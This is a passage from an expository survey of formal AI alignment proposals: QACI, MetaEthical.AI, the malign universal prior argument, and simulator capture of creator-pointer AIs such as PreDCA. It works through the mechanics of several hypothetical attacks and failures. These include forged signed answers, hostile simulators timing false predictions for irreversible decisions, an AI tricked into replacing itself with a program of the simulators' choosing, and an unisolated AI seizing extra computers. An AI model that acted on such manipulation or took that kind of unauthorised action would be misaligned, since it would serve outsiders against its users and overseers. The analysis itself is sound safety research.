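Tamsin Leake, who founded the research organisation Orthogonal, wanted to avoid defining the person. Leake took from PreDCA the idea of serving a user as they were before the AI started, but doubted that PreDCA's mathematics would pick out the right part of that user. Leake's alternative, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), uses a period of about a week that starts with one computer file, the question, and ends with another, the answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer file would have contained if the question file had been different.

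Leake calls these files blobs. A blob is a string of bits, which is much more definite than an agent or a utility function. A random blob several gigabytes long is also unlikely to appear anywhere else.

Suppose Anna is the user. Her computer fills a file with random bits and immediately reads it back. If the file looks random, as it will in the real world, nothing more happens. If it contains a readable question, Anna spends the week on it and saves an answer. The real Anna may therefore never answer a question, but she has to be ready to. The designers launch the AI only after the week is over, so it has no chance to manipulate her.

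### The definitions

Leake and Persson's 2023 paper *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* states the proposal mathematically. A world-state $\omega$ is the complete state of a universe at one moment, and $\alpha$ is that universe's initial state. The moment reached after $n$ steps of computation has a weight proportional to $1/(n+1)^2$. A world $10^{60}$ steps from its beginning therefore loses about 400 bits of weight, whereas it would lose $10^{60}$ bits if the weight halved at each step.

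To find a blob $b$, the AI considers pairs of programs. The program $f$ splits a world-state into the blob and $\tau$, which is everything else. The program $g$ puts a world-state back together from $\tau$ and any blob $b'$ of the same length. If the universe were a Game of Life grid, for example, $f$ might read a certain row of cells and $g$ might write a new row in its place. The two programs must work together for every possible blob, so that $f(g(b',\tau)) = (b',\tau)$. In simplified form, the extent to which a universe contains $b$ is

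$$L(b) = \sum_{f,g} K(f,g\mid\xi)\;\delta(\omega)\;\operatorname*{average}_{b'}\left[\frac{S(\omega,\,g(b',\tau))}{R}\right]$$

$K$ is a simplicity weight, and $\xi$ is information that several searches share. $\delta$ weights each world-state by how well it fits the period the AI is searching, and only the best-fitting states count for each pair of programs. $S$ measures how much of their past the real and altered worlds share, and $R$ is the running time of the two programs.

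An answer needs a signature, because otherwise the AI would accept whichever string was easiest to find. The signature comes from a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. If $q'$ is the question and $\pi$ is the answer's text, the AI looks for

$$\text{hash}(\pi, q')\;\|\;\pi$$

where $\|$ means that one string follows the other. Leake and Persson set the signature's length at $2^{31}$ bits, about 270 megabytes. They think that if this isn't long enough, the scheme has a fundamental flaw that no manageable length would fix.

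Two more blobs help the AI find the right world. The designers create the first, $\mu_1$, before the question file $q$, and the second, $\mu_2$, after it but before they launch the AI. Each could contain a copy of Wikipedia. The AI looks for $q$ in the future of $\mu_1$ and requires $\mu_2$ to come later than $q$. The final score of an action $a$ is roughly

$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum P(\alpha)\,K(\xi)\,L(\mu_1)\,L(\mu_2)\,L(q)\sum_u A(u)\,u(a)$$

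The first sum covers all possible universes, all choices of $\xi$ and all places where the three blobs might be. A scoring function $u$ gives each action a number from 0 to 1, and $A(u)$ is the share of the answers found there that are equivalent to $u$.

### One question worked through

Suppose the random file appears on Anna's disk at nine o'clock on a Monday. In one hypothesised universe, the AI finds the file and replaces it with the text "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to fill the space. Everything else about that moment stays the same.

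The AI predicts what happens next. The computer detects that the file isn't random, Anna reads it, and a week later she saves her answer. The computer hashes her text together with the question and stores the resulting signature in front of her text. The AI looks for a file of this form in the altered world's future, removes the signature and reads the rest as a mathematical expression for a scoring function. It ignores any text that doesn't evaluate to one.

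Suppose there are only two possible actions, X and Y. Anna's answer scores X at 0.9 and Y at 0.3. The AI also finds a false match for the question file on an unrelated disk, and the "answer" there scores X at 0 and Y at 1. The real question file has 16 times the weight of the false one. But Anna's answer is hard to find, so it has a weight of 0.04, while the false answer has a weight of 1.

If the AI multiplied these weights together, the real file would have a weight of 0.64 and the false one a weight of 1. X would score 0.35 and Y 0.73, so the false match would decide the outcome. Leake and Persson therefore rescale the answers at each question location to add up to 1. The real file then outweighs the false one by 16 to 1, so X scores 0.85 and Y scores 0.34.

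No computer could carry out these sums. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, which presents an earlier version of the scheme, describes its formula as highly uncomputable. The hope is that an AI can make good guesses about the result, just as a person can guess, without simulating the history of the universe, that a teenager in the next room is more likely to be thinking about his father than about the pope's uncle.

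### More than a week to think

A week is too short to work out what an AI should do with the world, so Anna can write an answer that calls the same procedure again with a new question containing her notes. The next Anna starts on the same Monday, remembers nothing of the earlier week, and continues from the notes. A thousand years of work takes about 52,000 such weeks. Because the AI evaluates answers as mathematics, Anna can also write down a calculation too long for any real computer, and the next Anna will receive the result.

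A long chain can break, for instance if a truck hits Anna on the way to work. If each week has a 1% chance of failing, a chain of 100 weeks succeeds about 37% of the time. Leake suggests branching networks in which several Annas work on each stage and the next Anna compares their results. With three per stage and independent failures, the chance that all three fail at any of 100 stages is about 0.01%. But the failures aren't fully independent, since every Anna begins on the same Monday in the same state of health, so if one is coming down with flu, all of them are.

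### Finding a machine, a person or a file

The schemes differ in what the AI has to find in a universe:

| Scheme | What the designers supply | What the AI must find | What it must still work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreDCA | The AI's own program | The machine, then its makers or user | Their utility function |
| Christiano's 2012 proposal | A record of one person's inputs and outputs | A program that behaves like the person | The result of a long deliberation |
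| QACI | A random question file and two other blobs | Those three files, then a signed answer | What the answer evaluates to |

An address is fairly short, at about 400 bits. The observable universe has a volume of about $4 \times 10^{80}$ cubic metres, so picking out one cubic metre takes 268 bits. Picking out one millisecond since the Big Bang takes 69 more, and specifying a position within the cubic metre to the nearest micrometre takes another 60.

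For QACI, the AI also needs a program that reads computer memory from a physical description of the world. If this program takes 5,000 bits, finding four files separately takes 21,600 bits. The shared information $\xi$ reduces the total to 6,600 bits, because the reading program is counted only once. A program that contained the question file itself would need more than two billion bits, so the AI would strongly favor one that finds the file on Anna's disk.

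A free-standing model of Anna's brain, with its trillions of connections, could be far longer than either of these. The shortest program that fits Christiano's record might therefore be a model of the whole universe, together with Anna's address and a rule for translating her nerve signals into the format of the record. The AI would then find her much as it finds a file. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, an AI doesn't need an address for its own machine because it searches for its own source code, but it must then apply the precursor test and the steps that follow it.

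QACI is simple to specify partly because it doesn't check that Anna made the AI, or even that she is the one who answers. If an intruder occupies her office for the week and answers in her place, the AI will serve the intruder.

### Files in the wrong place

Leake distinguishes accidental false matches from hostile ones. The accidental ones should point in random directions, so Leake hopes they will mostly cancel out when the AI averages the scores. The earlier sketch, however, warns that useless matches might outweigh the real one.

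The signature gives less protection than its length suggests. It only looks random, and a short program can calculate it from the question and the answer, whereas no short program can produce the question file, which is random. Suppose part of a disk contains only zeros. The program $f$ could calculate a signed answer itself, then read each 0 on the disk as the matching bit of that answer and each 1 as the opposite bit. It would return an answer that nobody wrote, and $g$ could reverse the process for any other blob. A similar trick makes a rock seem to run a chess program.

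The forgery needs extra bits to write the hash function and the false answer. If that takes 3,000 bits, Anna's real answer far outweighs the forgery. But if she doesn't answer, only the forgeries remain, and the rescaling gives them full weight. Leake and Persson want a hash that takes so much computation that neither $f$ nor $g$ would calculate it, and hope to find a more formal way to check this. A long running time alone does little to reduce a program's weight, because even $10^{15}$ steps lower it by only about 50 bits.

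Later AIs are a more active danger, because one of them could fill the future with correctly signed answers that suit its own goals. Leake defends against this by counting only the best-fitting world-states, which are meant to be those soonest after the question. Anna's answer arrives within a week, before most attackers have had time to act. The rule won't help if somebody launches a hostile AI during that week, which Leake lists as an unsolved problem.

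Quantum physics may help attackers too. On the many-worlds interpretation, a machine that fills a disk with quantum noise produces every possible file, each in some branch of the universe. An alien AI could use this to create copies of Anna's question file without having heard of her. Each copy would exist in only a tiny fraction of branches, but so would Anna's file if it also came from quantum noise. Leake doesn't know whether this would let aliens capture the search, and has asked people who know more physics for help.

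Even if the AI finds every file, different hypotheses may contain different Annas with different answers. As with PreDCA's weighted sums, a plain average favours the Annas who score actions more extremely. Leake has considered giving each scoring function a fixed budget of votes, or using a bargaining method called Rose that is designed to resist threats. Neither method would show which hypotheses should count, and some hypotheses may contain agents who planned their answers to influence the AI.

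### A question that chance would never produce

Anna knows that the file is supposed to be random. If she opens it and reads a sentence in English, she can be practically certain that she is in a hypothetical world, because the chance that random bits would spell out one particular question is less than 1 in 2 to the power of two billion. She might panic, or spend the week on philosophy. Leake replies that some people, Leake included, understand the situation well enough to carry on. The hypothetical Anna can affect the real world only through her answer, so if she cares about that world, she should do the job. The choice of person is therefore important, and the AI has to predict how someone would act in a situation that no real person has ever experienced.

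The altered world also has to be physically plausible. $S$ is above zero only if some earlier state could have led to both the real world and the altered one, which is impossible in a strictly deterministic universe. If the bits came from a physical source of noise, that noise could have produced the new question instead. Everything else stays as it was, so a backup or checksum made before the replacement would no longer match the file. Anna's computer might then report an error and never show her the question. If the computer reads the file immediately, there is little time for such traces to form.

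### Orthogonal's programme

*Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* (2023) divides alignment into two tasks: writing a mathematical goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and building an AI that pursues whatever mathematical goal it receives. QACI was Orthogonal's best candidate for the first task.

The AI in the 2023 version makes one choice and then halts. Its action might be a command for a Linux computer, and Leake expects the best command would build and launch a better AI. The first AI's only goal is to find an action with a high score, regardless of what happens to the world. Its designers would therefore have to isolate it very thoroughly, or it might seize more computers to improve its guess at the best action.

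A commenter objected that this plan would work only if the AI were far more intelligent than people. The commenter would prefer a friendly system of roughly human ability, whose power its designers could increase gradually. This is a serious practical objection, because people could learn little about QACI from trying it on weak systems. Leake is confident because even a human can make some useful guesses about what Anna would say, but making such guesses is much easier than finding a plan that she would endorse after a thousand years of thought.

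In *Orthogonal*, the 2023 announcement of the organisation of that name, Leake said QACI was its main agenda for the moment. Leake described QACI's mathematics as a solid foundation with much more work to do, including finding errors in the definitions, making the blobs harder to forge and designing a version that can act more than once.

### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is a third approach, which reads values from the brain but does more than infer a utility function from behaviour. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the brains in it. For each brain, the AI looks for a decision algorithm whose structure matches the brain's causal processes and that explains the brain's behaviour most compactly.

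The first condition addresses part of the problem that Mindermann and Armstrong raised. A list of behaviours doesn't have the same causal structure as a brain, so Ku's method would reject the account in which Anna has no preferences and merely acts out such a list. Ku also gives the AI an account of what a brain's beliefs and values refer to, and of how people judge their own values. These are strong philosophical commitments, and in the comments on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, one reader prefers Christiano's proposal because it leaves such questions to the person who deliberates.

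### Whose reflection counts

Leaving questions to the person gives that person a great deal of power. According to one reply to *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, QACI would maximise diamonds if the people in the interval wanted that. The reply presents this as acceptable because the purpose was always to carry out the user's values.

Soto's worry about locking in today's opinions applies here too. Leake replies that a reasonable person would use the week to ask for a world in which people can keep changing their minds. That depends on the person being reasonable, and probably clever as well. An early reader of Christiano's proposal noted that a village fool would fail at the task, and asked how we could know that an ordinary intelligent person wouldn't.

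Christiano hopes that a long enough deliberation will settle down, so that its starting point matters less. The reader who preferred Christiano's proposal to the one by Ku doubts that people's basic principles determine their moral views. Those views seem to depend heavily on people's surroundings, particularly on how they compete for status, and some people want to protect their opinions from further reflection. In QACI, Anna's surroundings during her thousand years consist mostly of notes from other Annas. The other Annas share her blind spots, and a persuasive mistake in one week's notes could carry over into every later week. She could ask colleagues for criticism, but they would also start again every Monday.

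## Why a simplicity prior might favour hostile simulations

Creator pointers and their alternatives all leave the AI with a collection of possible universes, which it weights using a simplicity prior. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that Solomonoff's universal prior may give a lot of weight to *malign hypotheses*. A malign hypothesis predicts well because it contains agents who choose its predictions in order to influence whoever relies on them. The argument is about prediction in general, so it applies even to a system with no goals that only forecasts the weather.

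In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu illustrates the underlying problem with an invented programming language. It works like Python, except that programmers must type every letter and digit ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. A program of 1,000 characters, nearly all of them letters, would take almost 10,000. But the language keeps Python's `exec` command, which runs any text in quotation marks as an ordinary Python program. Typing this command takes 40 letters and a few symbols, so the shortest version of the program uses it and has about 1,044 characters. If the new language had security features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them.

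The universal prior favours short programs, no matter how long they take to run. The shortest program that prints our data might therefore do so by simulating another universe.

### The argument

Suppose a computer uses the universal prior to predict what a camera will record, and people are about to base an important decision on its predictions. The natural program simulates our universe from the beginning and reads off the camera's data. Christiano and Xu argue from four premises that a different kind of program may make the same predictions with fewer bits.

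1. Short programs can contain universes with intelligent life. Xu's example is the Game of Life, whose rules take about 4 bytes in a suitable language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for an instruction to read a certain cell at regular intervals, and rounds the total up to 16.

2. Some of that life would want to influence users of the prior. Inhabitants who find that their physics is very simple will realise that their universe is among the prior's hypotheses. If somebody elsewhere is using the prior to decide which program to run next, they might get that person to run a copy of them.

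3. They can choose what their universe outputs. One program in the prior simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could control that program's output by moving iron. Inhabitants of other universes would look for the places that short programs are most likely to read, such as cells near the starting pattern.

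4. Picking out such a place may take fewer bits than picking out the camera in our universe.

The simulators work out what the camera will record and send exactly that, so their program passes every test. When the important decision arrives, they send a false prediction. Turning hostile doesn't have to make the program longer, because its inhabitants come up with the plan themselves.

### Counting the bits

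Let $p$ be the number of bits needed to describe our physics and its starting conditions, and $c$ the number needed to pick out the camera and read its data. A malign program instead needs $u$ bits to describe the simulators' universe, $o$ bits to say where to read the output, and $d$ bits to account for the chance that the inhabitants try this and succeed (a chance of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits).

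The simulators also have to send our camera's data and not somebody else's. Suppose they choose targets at random, with the odds that the prior itself gives, but skip everyone who isn't using the prior for an important decision. If important uses make up a fraction $2^{-a}$ of the prior, skipping the rest makes each of them $2^a$ times as likely and saves $a$ bits. People in this debate call the saving the "anthropic update". The two lengths are then

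$$\text{natural} = p + c \qquad\qquad \text{malign} = u + o + d + (p + c - a)$$

Both programs include the description of our own universe, so it cancels out. The malign program is shorter if $a > u + o + d$.

As a made-up example, let $p$ be 1,000 bits and $c$ be 5,400 bits, with 5,000 for a program that reads computer memory and 400 for an address in space and time. Xu's 16 bytes (128 bits) cover $u$ and $o$, and $d$ is 10.

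| What the simulators can skip | $a$ | Natural program | Malign program | Favoured by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unimportant decisions, and users whose universal machine makes the simulators' universe look complicated | 40 | 6,400 | 6,498 | Natural, by $2^{98}$ to 1 |
| Just enough to cover their costs | 138 | 6,400 | 6,400 | Neither |
| Every place in our universe except a trillion cameras that matter | 360 | 6,400 | 6,178 | Malign, by $2^{222}$ to 1 |

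The first row uses the upper end of Xu's guesses, that one universe in a billion uses a suitable machine and one decision in a thousand is important. Even with the shorter description this gives, the simulators win only if they also avoid most of the bits needed to locate a camera in a mostly empty universe, as in the last row. The result therefore depends on how rare important uses of the prior are, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

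Xu also argues that the data behind an important decision would contain about a megabyte of information, which leaves ample room for a 16-byte universe. But this comparison is wrong because the natural program accounts for the same data. The malign program has to be shorter than the natural program, however large the data file is.

Michael Cohen, who works on the safety of idealised agents, points out another competitor to the malign program in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A harmless program could make the anthropic update directly, by containing a formal definition of an important use of the prior and considering only data that fit it. In the example, this program beats the malign one if the definition takes fewer than 138 bits, or about 17 typed characters. That seems very short for a definition of "important", though 128 bits also seems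 very short for describing a civilisation.

### Life, motives and costs

Xu's figure for a starting pattern is based on small patterns with interesting behaviour. Ten live cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever, and a variant of the Game of Life has a self-replicating pattern of 12 cells. Neither pattern is anything like a civilisation. Xu replies that the argument needs only one suitable universe, and allows anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes for it. At the upper end of this range, the argument would fail in the example above. A thousand bytes is 8,000 bits, but $a$ can't exceed 6,400, since the simulators can't save more bits than it takes to describe our camera.

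Life also takes a long time to appear, and specifying a very late moment in a universe's history may take many bits. Wyeth lists this among the obstacles for simulators in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). But some enormous numbers take few bits to specify, and the program could also start reading when an unusual pattern appears, which the inhabitants could create when they were ready. Besides, the natural program also has to specify when the camera starts recording.

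The simulators would need huge amounts of computing power to predict other universes, and might prefer to use it for themselves. According to Xu, they might still find the predictions worthwhile, because a single large effort could give them influence in many universes. Christiano suggests that they could try this with a probability of only 1%, which would give them a 7-bit penalty under the simplicity prior.

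Cohen objects that a civilisation that cares a little about other universes won't devote itself to them with a small probability, because sensible agents don't behave that way. If one slot machine always pays 0.9 and another pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, nobody sensible tosses a coin and then acts as though they knew what the second machine would pay. Christiano answers that randomising is only one available strategy, and that a civilisation seeking influence will pick the best one. This is a good answer if the civilisation already wants influence, but it doesn't show that many civilisations would want it.

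Simulators with opposite aims might also cancel each other out. Xu replies that a universe's weight in the prior falls so quickly with the length of its description that the simplest universe whose simulators want to influence the AI may dominate. If a hundred such universes were equally simple, the simulators in each could act with a probability of 1%, or they could strike a bargain with the others.

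### Writing on a tape that nobody can see

A Turing machine can do its calculations on work tapes and print its results on a separate output tape. The simulators then live on a work tape, and nothing in their world shows them what reaches the output. Cohen gives the example of a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape. Each tape shows a 0 or a 1, so there are $10 \times 2^3 = 80$ situations in which the machine might print something. In each one, it can print a 0, a 1 or nothing. That makes $3^{80}$ possible output rules, or about $2^{127}$. The physics of the simulated world is the same under all of them, so the simulators can only guess which rule applies, however intelligent they are.

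Christiano replies that these simple rules wouldn't read a camera either. A camera's data might be a pattern of magnetism on one piece of a moving hard disk, and finding and decoding it takes a lot of extra machinery. The fair comparison is between that machinery and the machinery needed to read something the simulators built to be found. They could arrange matter in star-sized clumps, produce the highest-energy events in their universe or build a quadrillion cameras, and they could do many such things at once.

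This seems right. If the simulators don't know whether a program will read their signal normally or with the 0s and 1s swapped, for example, they can guess, which loses them one bit. But the reply assumes that a deliberate signal is easier to find than an ordinary camera, and Christiano concedes that the camera has the advantage of coming earlier in history, when there is less to search through.

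### Matching a real history

The simulators don't know which of the prior's countless users we are, but they can send predictions for many targets and give each a share of the weight. The formula already accounts for this splitting of the weight, and $a$ gets smaller as important uses of the prior become more common. One reviewer of Xu's essay complains that nobody has tried to count the simulators and the users up to a given program length.

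The simulators must also reproduce everything in our history that happened by chance. Suppose the camera has recorded 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. No short program predicts them, so the natural hypothesis needs 10,000 bits to list them. Simulators who know that the coin is fair can only produce each sequence with its true probability, which also takes 10,000 bits, so the tosses favour neither hypothesis. But if the simulators think the coin lands heads 60% of the time, their hypothesis needs about 0.03 more bits per toss, or 294 bits in total. That is more than the lead in the last row of the table.

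An ideal predictor would pick up even much smaller discrepancies. Simulations soon lose their weight if they depart from the statistics of real histories, and even those that match explain the record no better than reality does. This is a serious problem for careless simulators, but very careful ones might still learn the exact laws of our physics, and an ordinary predictor couldn't tell a very good simulation from a perfect one.

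Wei Dai suggested that the simulators could win by running many simulations. If they lived under the same laws of physics as we do and ran a trillion simulations of our planet, each with as much weight as the real one, we would almost certainly be in a simulation. But it takes about 40 bits to specify one of a trillion simulations, so each gets about a trillionth of their shared weight. Running extra copies therefore adds no weight, unless the copies happen to be in places that are easy to describe. Wyeth also denies that a trillion simulations would have a trillion times the weight of one.

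Another reason Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously is that the universal prior does not specify that the data will come from a computer or a robot. The data could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so the natural program has to use bits to specify an inhabited planet and a sensor attached to a mind. The simulators avoid most of this because they only care about decision-makers. Wyeth compares the reasoning to that of somebody who is surprised to be conscious rather than a rock and concludes that a conscious creator must have wanted them to exist.

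### Victims who see it coming

In the comments on Wyeth's essay, one reader proposes that people using the prior, who can read the argument too, refuse to be influenced, since nobody would bother to simulate a victim who ignores simulators. Another replies that agents need beliefs before they can decide anything, and that a malign hypothesis would seem like an ordinary belief about the world. The victim would find that most of their options now appeared to have terrible consequences, without noticing that anyone was making a demand.

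The blogger nostalgebraist develops the idea of refusal further in the comments on *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). If simulators and victims are the same sort of being, they would all prefer that nobody manipulated the prior. Beings who reason alike will make the same decision, so each should refrain, and the prior would then be safe to use. In 2020, Xu had considered a similar symmetry, in which everyone distrusts the prior and nobody uses it. Xu noted that this breaks down if the inhabitants of some universes don't notice the danger, for instance because they have so much computing power that they start using a close approximation of the prior as soon as they discover it.

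### One false prediction

The guarantee for Bayesian mixtures limits the damage the simulators can do. In the example, the universal prior's total loss can exceed the natural program's by at most 6,400 bits. Each false prediction made with 99.9% confidence adds about 10 bits of loss, so the simulators can cause at most about 640 such errors, however much data there is. One reviewer of Xu's essay argues that enough training data would therefore remove the problem, although nobody can calculate how much is enough.

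The guarantee limits the number of errors but not their timing. The simulators could save their false predictions for decisions that people can't reverse, or for questions whose answers nobody will check. For example, a forecast of whether a new machine will be safe for a century may never be corrected. The guarantee also assumes that the data don't depend on the predictor. Once people act on its forecasts, the world contains the predictor, and because the universal prior is uncomputable, the world no longer counts as a computable environment.

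Wyeth adds that interventions should become rarer with time. The simulators will want to intervene at pivotal moments, which are easy to describe, and only about a million moments can have a description of exactly 20 bits. The predictor would eventually learn from a long run of ordinary moments that nobody was interfering. But the complexity of a date grows so slowly that the predictor could keep giving weight to interference for many years, particularly around important events.

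### Priors that make the attack harder

The simulators' program has to run for a very long time, which suggests a penalty for slowness. A speed prior divides a program's weight by its running time $T$, giving

$$2^{-\ell}\,/\,T$$

If the natural program takes $10^{60}$ steps and the malign one $10^{90}$, the malign program's penalty is about 100 bits larger. That would reverse a narrow lead, but would only reduce the 222-bit lead in the last row of the table to 122 bits. Xu also reports an argument by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that fast programs may be malign as well. A program might solve a task by searching for a neural network and then running it. Searching for the fastest network takes time, so the fastest program overall may use a slower network, and that network could use the extra running time to pursue its own goals.

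A stricter option is to consider only programs below a certain length that finish within a fixed number of steps. A reader of Wyeth's essay favours this because the usual limit on prediction errors still holds relative to any program that meets both conditions. The time limit would also exclude a full simulation of our universe, so the predictor would have to rely on approximations, as scientists do. A critic replies that one of those approximations might be a compact reasoner with its own goals, which could stay within the error limit by choosing its errors carefully.

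Cohen has proposed a prior that weights Turing machines by their number of internal states instead of the length of their descriptions. Machines with the same number of states get the same weight, so one with an orderly table of instructions has no advantage over one with a random table. An output rule that reads a conspicuous place has no advantage either, which strengthens Cohen's argument that the inhabitants couldn't guess where to send a signal. But if the machines have random input tapes, at least one with a modest number of states will be universal and will run whatever program is on its tape. Within that machine, each extra bit of program halves the program's weight, as in Solomonoff's prior, so the original problem returns.

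Xu also considers choosing the universal machine at random, for example by basing it on very precise historical data. The simulators would then have trouble finding users whose machine favoured them. Xu estimates that this would reduce their advantage by 20 to 30 bits, which would change the outcome only if that advantage were already small.

### Predictors that someone could build

The universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody can run it. The simulators can influence this prior, but they can't predict its users. As nostalgebraist points out, they live inside a computable program, so they can't simulate anyone who uses an uncomputable prior. They can only study people who use an approximation. Practical approximations favour programs that finish quickly, and a program that has to evolve a civilisation first is extremely slow, so the simulators can't influence these approximations.

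Simulating a victim is also circular. If the victim's prior includes the simulators' universe, a full simulation of the victim must include a copy of the simulators. The copy runs more slowly than the original simulators, so by the time it reaches the moment when the victim reads their output, the originals are already far past that moment.

One reader replies that the simulated agents could reason about the victim instead of simulating everything. An expert who is one of ten advisers to a government can often guess whom it will trust without simulating it. Chess programs can play well while assuming that moves far in the future will be random. nostalgebraist answers that small errors may grow when each side is approximating the other's approximation. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, for instance, the only consistent prediction about two players who can predict each other is that both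 move at random.

David Matolcsi avoids the issue by leaving Solomonoff's prior out of the argument. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), humanity must choose between going to war with some aliens and giving in to their demands. It asks a truthful machine, the Oracle, whether, in ten years, its President will approve of the outcome of each choice. The Oracle reasons that advanced civilisations could easily run many simulations of an Oracle in this situation. It concludes that it is probably in one of them and that the simulators probably share the aliens' values. It therefore expects them to show it an approving President only if it recommends giving in.

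Suppose the Oracle assigns a 99.9% probability to being in a simulation of this kind. In the real world, the President would approve with probability 0.9 after a war and 0.3 after giving in. The Oracle reports a probability of approval of about 0.999 for giving in and 0.0009 for war, so humanity gives in.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking for a probability, because the choice matters far more in the real world than in a small simulation. If it matters a million times as much, war scores $0.001 \times 0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 900$ and giving in scores about 301. Weighting the answers by their stakes therefore reverses the advice, unless the simulators could offer equally large rewards. Several readers doubt that the Oracle could work out what the simulators want. Matolcsi replies that simulators of every kind would like the Oracle to hand over power to an AI that finds out what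 they want.

Kosoy also thinks the danger doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior. Reviewing Xu's essay, Kosoy lists three conditions: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations, and enough reasoning ability to estimate what kinds of civilisation exist and what they want. The predictor needn't run the simulators' universe, because reasoning about that universe in general terms may be enough to change the predictor's output.

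Many simple predictors fail the last condition. For example, context tree weighting, which *Learning Universal Predictors* mentions as an approximation to Solomonoff's method, predicts each symbol from a limited number of those before it and has no hypotheses about civilisations. A very capable AI, on the other hand, might recognise the trap and avoid it, as people do. Wyeth and Matolcsi both doubt that the problem will matter much in practice, at least for now. Kosoy considers it unsafe to rely on an AI being too weak to think of simulators, and expects that any robust defence will have to abandon the Cartesian starting point. Kosoy thinks the simulators' biggest advantage is that they can use a shorter bridge rule.

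## When the apparent creators are simulators

Hypotheses in infra-Bayesian physicalism have no bridge rules, so simulators can't sway an AI by offering it a shorter one. But if the simplest universe that runs the AI's code is one in which some other civilisation simulates the Earth, a physicalist AI may still give that universe a lot of weight. This would be a problem for any AI, but it is worse for one whose goal depends on a pointer to its creators.

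Simulators have to lie to take over an AI with an ordinary goal. In the attack that Kosoy described to Filan, they convince the AI that it lives in their simulation, and that something wonderful will happen if it replaces itself with a certain program and something horrible will happen if it doesn't. The AI makes the switch and nothing wonderful happens, which refutes the simulation hypothesis, but by then the new program is in charge. Filan mentioned a variant in which the AI expects a catastrophe if it ever departs from an exact policy, so it never does, and never learns that the threat was empty.

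An AI with a creator pointer could end up serving simulators even if nobody lies to it. Suppose it believes that a civilisation in another universe is running it on a computer. If that were true, members of the civilisation would have caused the AI to exist, so the AI works out what they like and starts rearranging the Earth to suit them. Its reasoning is correct apart from its starting hypothesis, and its predictions may never fail. The guarantee that limits how often a malign hypothesis can mislead a forecaster doesn't help here, because it only limits false predictions.

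### Makers, impostors and rough copies

Simulators could capture the pointer as the AI's makers, by posing as its user, or by replacing the user with a rough copy.

The simulators pass Kosoy's test for a precursor, an agent that could have acted so that the AI's program never ran, because they could have left their computer switched off. The simulated engineers pass too, since they could have deleted the code inside the simulation. If the AI gave every precursor one vote, a civilisation of a trillion simulators would outvote the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived. The test gives no reason to exclude the simulators, and sometimes they are the right people. For example, a developer who tests an AI in a simulated office is both its simulator and its maker.

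Kosoy's later method identifies the user as the agent with the closest two-way connection to the AI. Suppose Anna reads the AI's screen and answers, and the camera picks up her answer after two seconds. Simulators can respond faster by pausing the simulation, reading the screen and altering a few pixels of the camera's next image, so that almost no time passes for the AI. Soto raised a version of this attack, and Kosoy had already suspected that a cleverly arranged simulation might make a hostile agent the user.

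Kosoy replied that the designers set a threshold, and every agent within it counts as a user, not just the fastest. If the threshold is ten seconds, both Anna and the simulators count, so the AI discards the hypothesis for having more than one user. Soto then asked whether the simulators could push Anna past the threshold. Kosoy thinks they can't, because the simulation has to match what the AI sees, and the AI sees Anna answering. Microscopic changes in her brain might delay her by a fraction of a second, but she would still answer well within ten seconds. A delay of more than eight seconds would show up on the camera.

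This rule only works against simulators who interact with the AI early. If they do nothing until much later, Anna is the only user and the rule doesn't eliminate the hypothesis. The AI would then try to help Anna, but it would believe that the simulators decide what its actions lead to.

Simulators might get around the threshold with a rough copy of Anna. To save computing power, they could imitate only what the AI can observe of her, such as her typing, face and voice. If the imitation is too crude for the agent detector to recognise as an agent, the simulators may be the only agents within the threshold, and the AI will accept them as its user. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says it is unclear whether this could happen, because the AI must be unable to tell the copy from a real person. Kosoy suggests that the detector could accept low-fidelity people as well. Any adequate copy of Anna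 may also turn out to be an agent that wants roughly what she wants.

But Anna may be easier to fake than this suggests, because simulators could use the heuristics that *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes for learning about a person without fully simulating them. A more tolerant detector might also accept things the designers wanted to exclude, such as a monitoring program.

### Discarding hypotheses with a hostile precursor

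Before considering anyone's wishes, PreDCA discards every hypothesis under which the AI has a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an AI that people built earlier. It discards these hypotheses because simulators whose wishes were merely ignored would still control the simulated world. They could let the simulated Anna thrive only if the AI handed them control, and an AI devoted to Anna would then hand it over.

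The classifier that sorts the precursors will sometimes be wrong. Suppose simulations start out four times as likely as ordinary hypotheses, and the classifier misses 1% of the simulations and wrongly discards 20% of the ordinary hypotheses, both measured by probability.

| | Simulations | Ordinary hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 80% | 20% |
| What survives the filter | 0.8% | 16% |
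| Share after rescaling | 4.8% | 95.2% |

The odds have gone from 4 to 1 in favour of simulation to 20 to 1 against, which leaves a 4.8% probability of simulation. To see how much influence the simulators could have at that probability, suppose the AI has mistaken them for humans and counts their wishes.

If the AI puts all utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds them up, weighted by probability, the simulators can extract concessions. A plan worth 0.9 to the human makers and nothing to the simulators scores 0.857. A plan worth 0.86 to the humans and 1 to the simulators scores 0.867, so the AI prefers it. The AI will accept a loss of up to 0.05 for the humans to raise the simulators from 0 to 1. A complete takeover, worth nothing to the humans, scores only 0.048. This depends on the common scale, because if the simulators' utilities could go up to 1,000, a takeover would score about 48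 and easily win.

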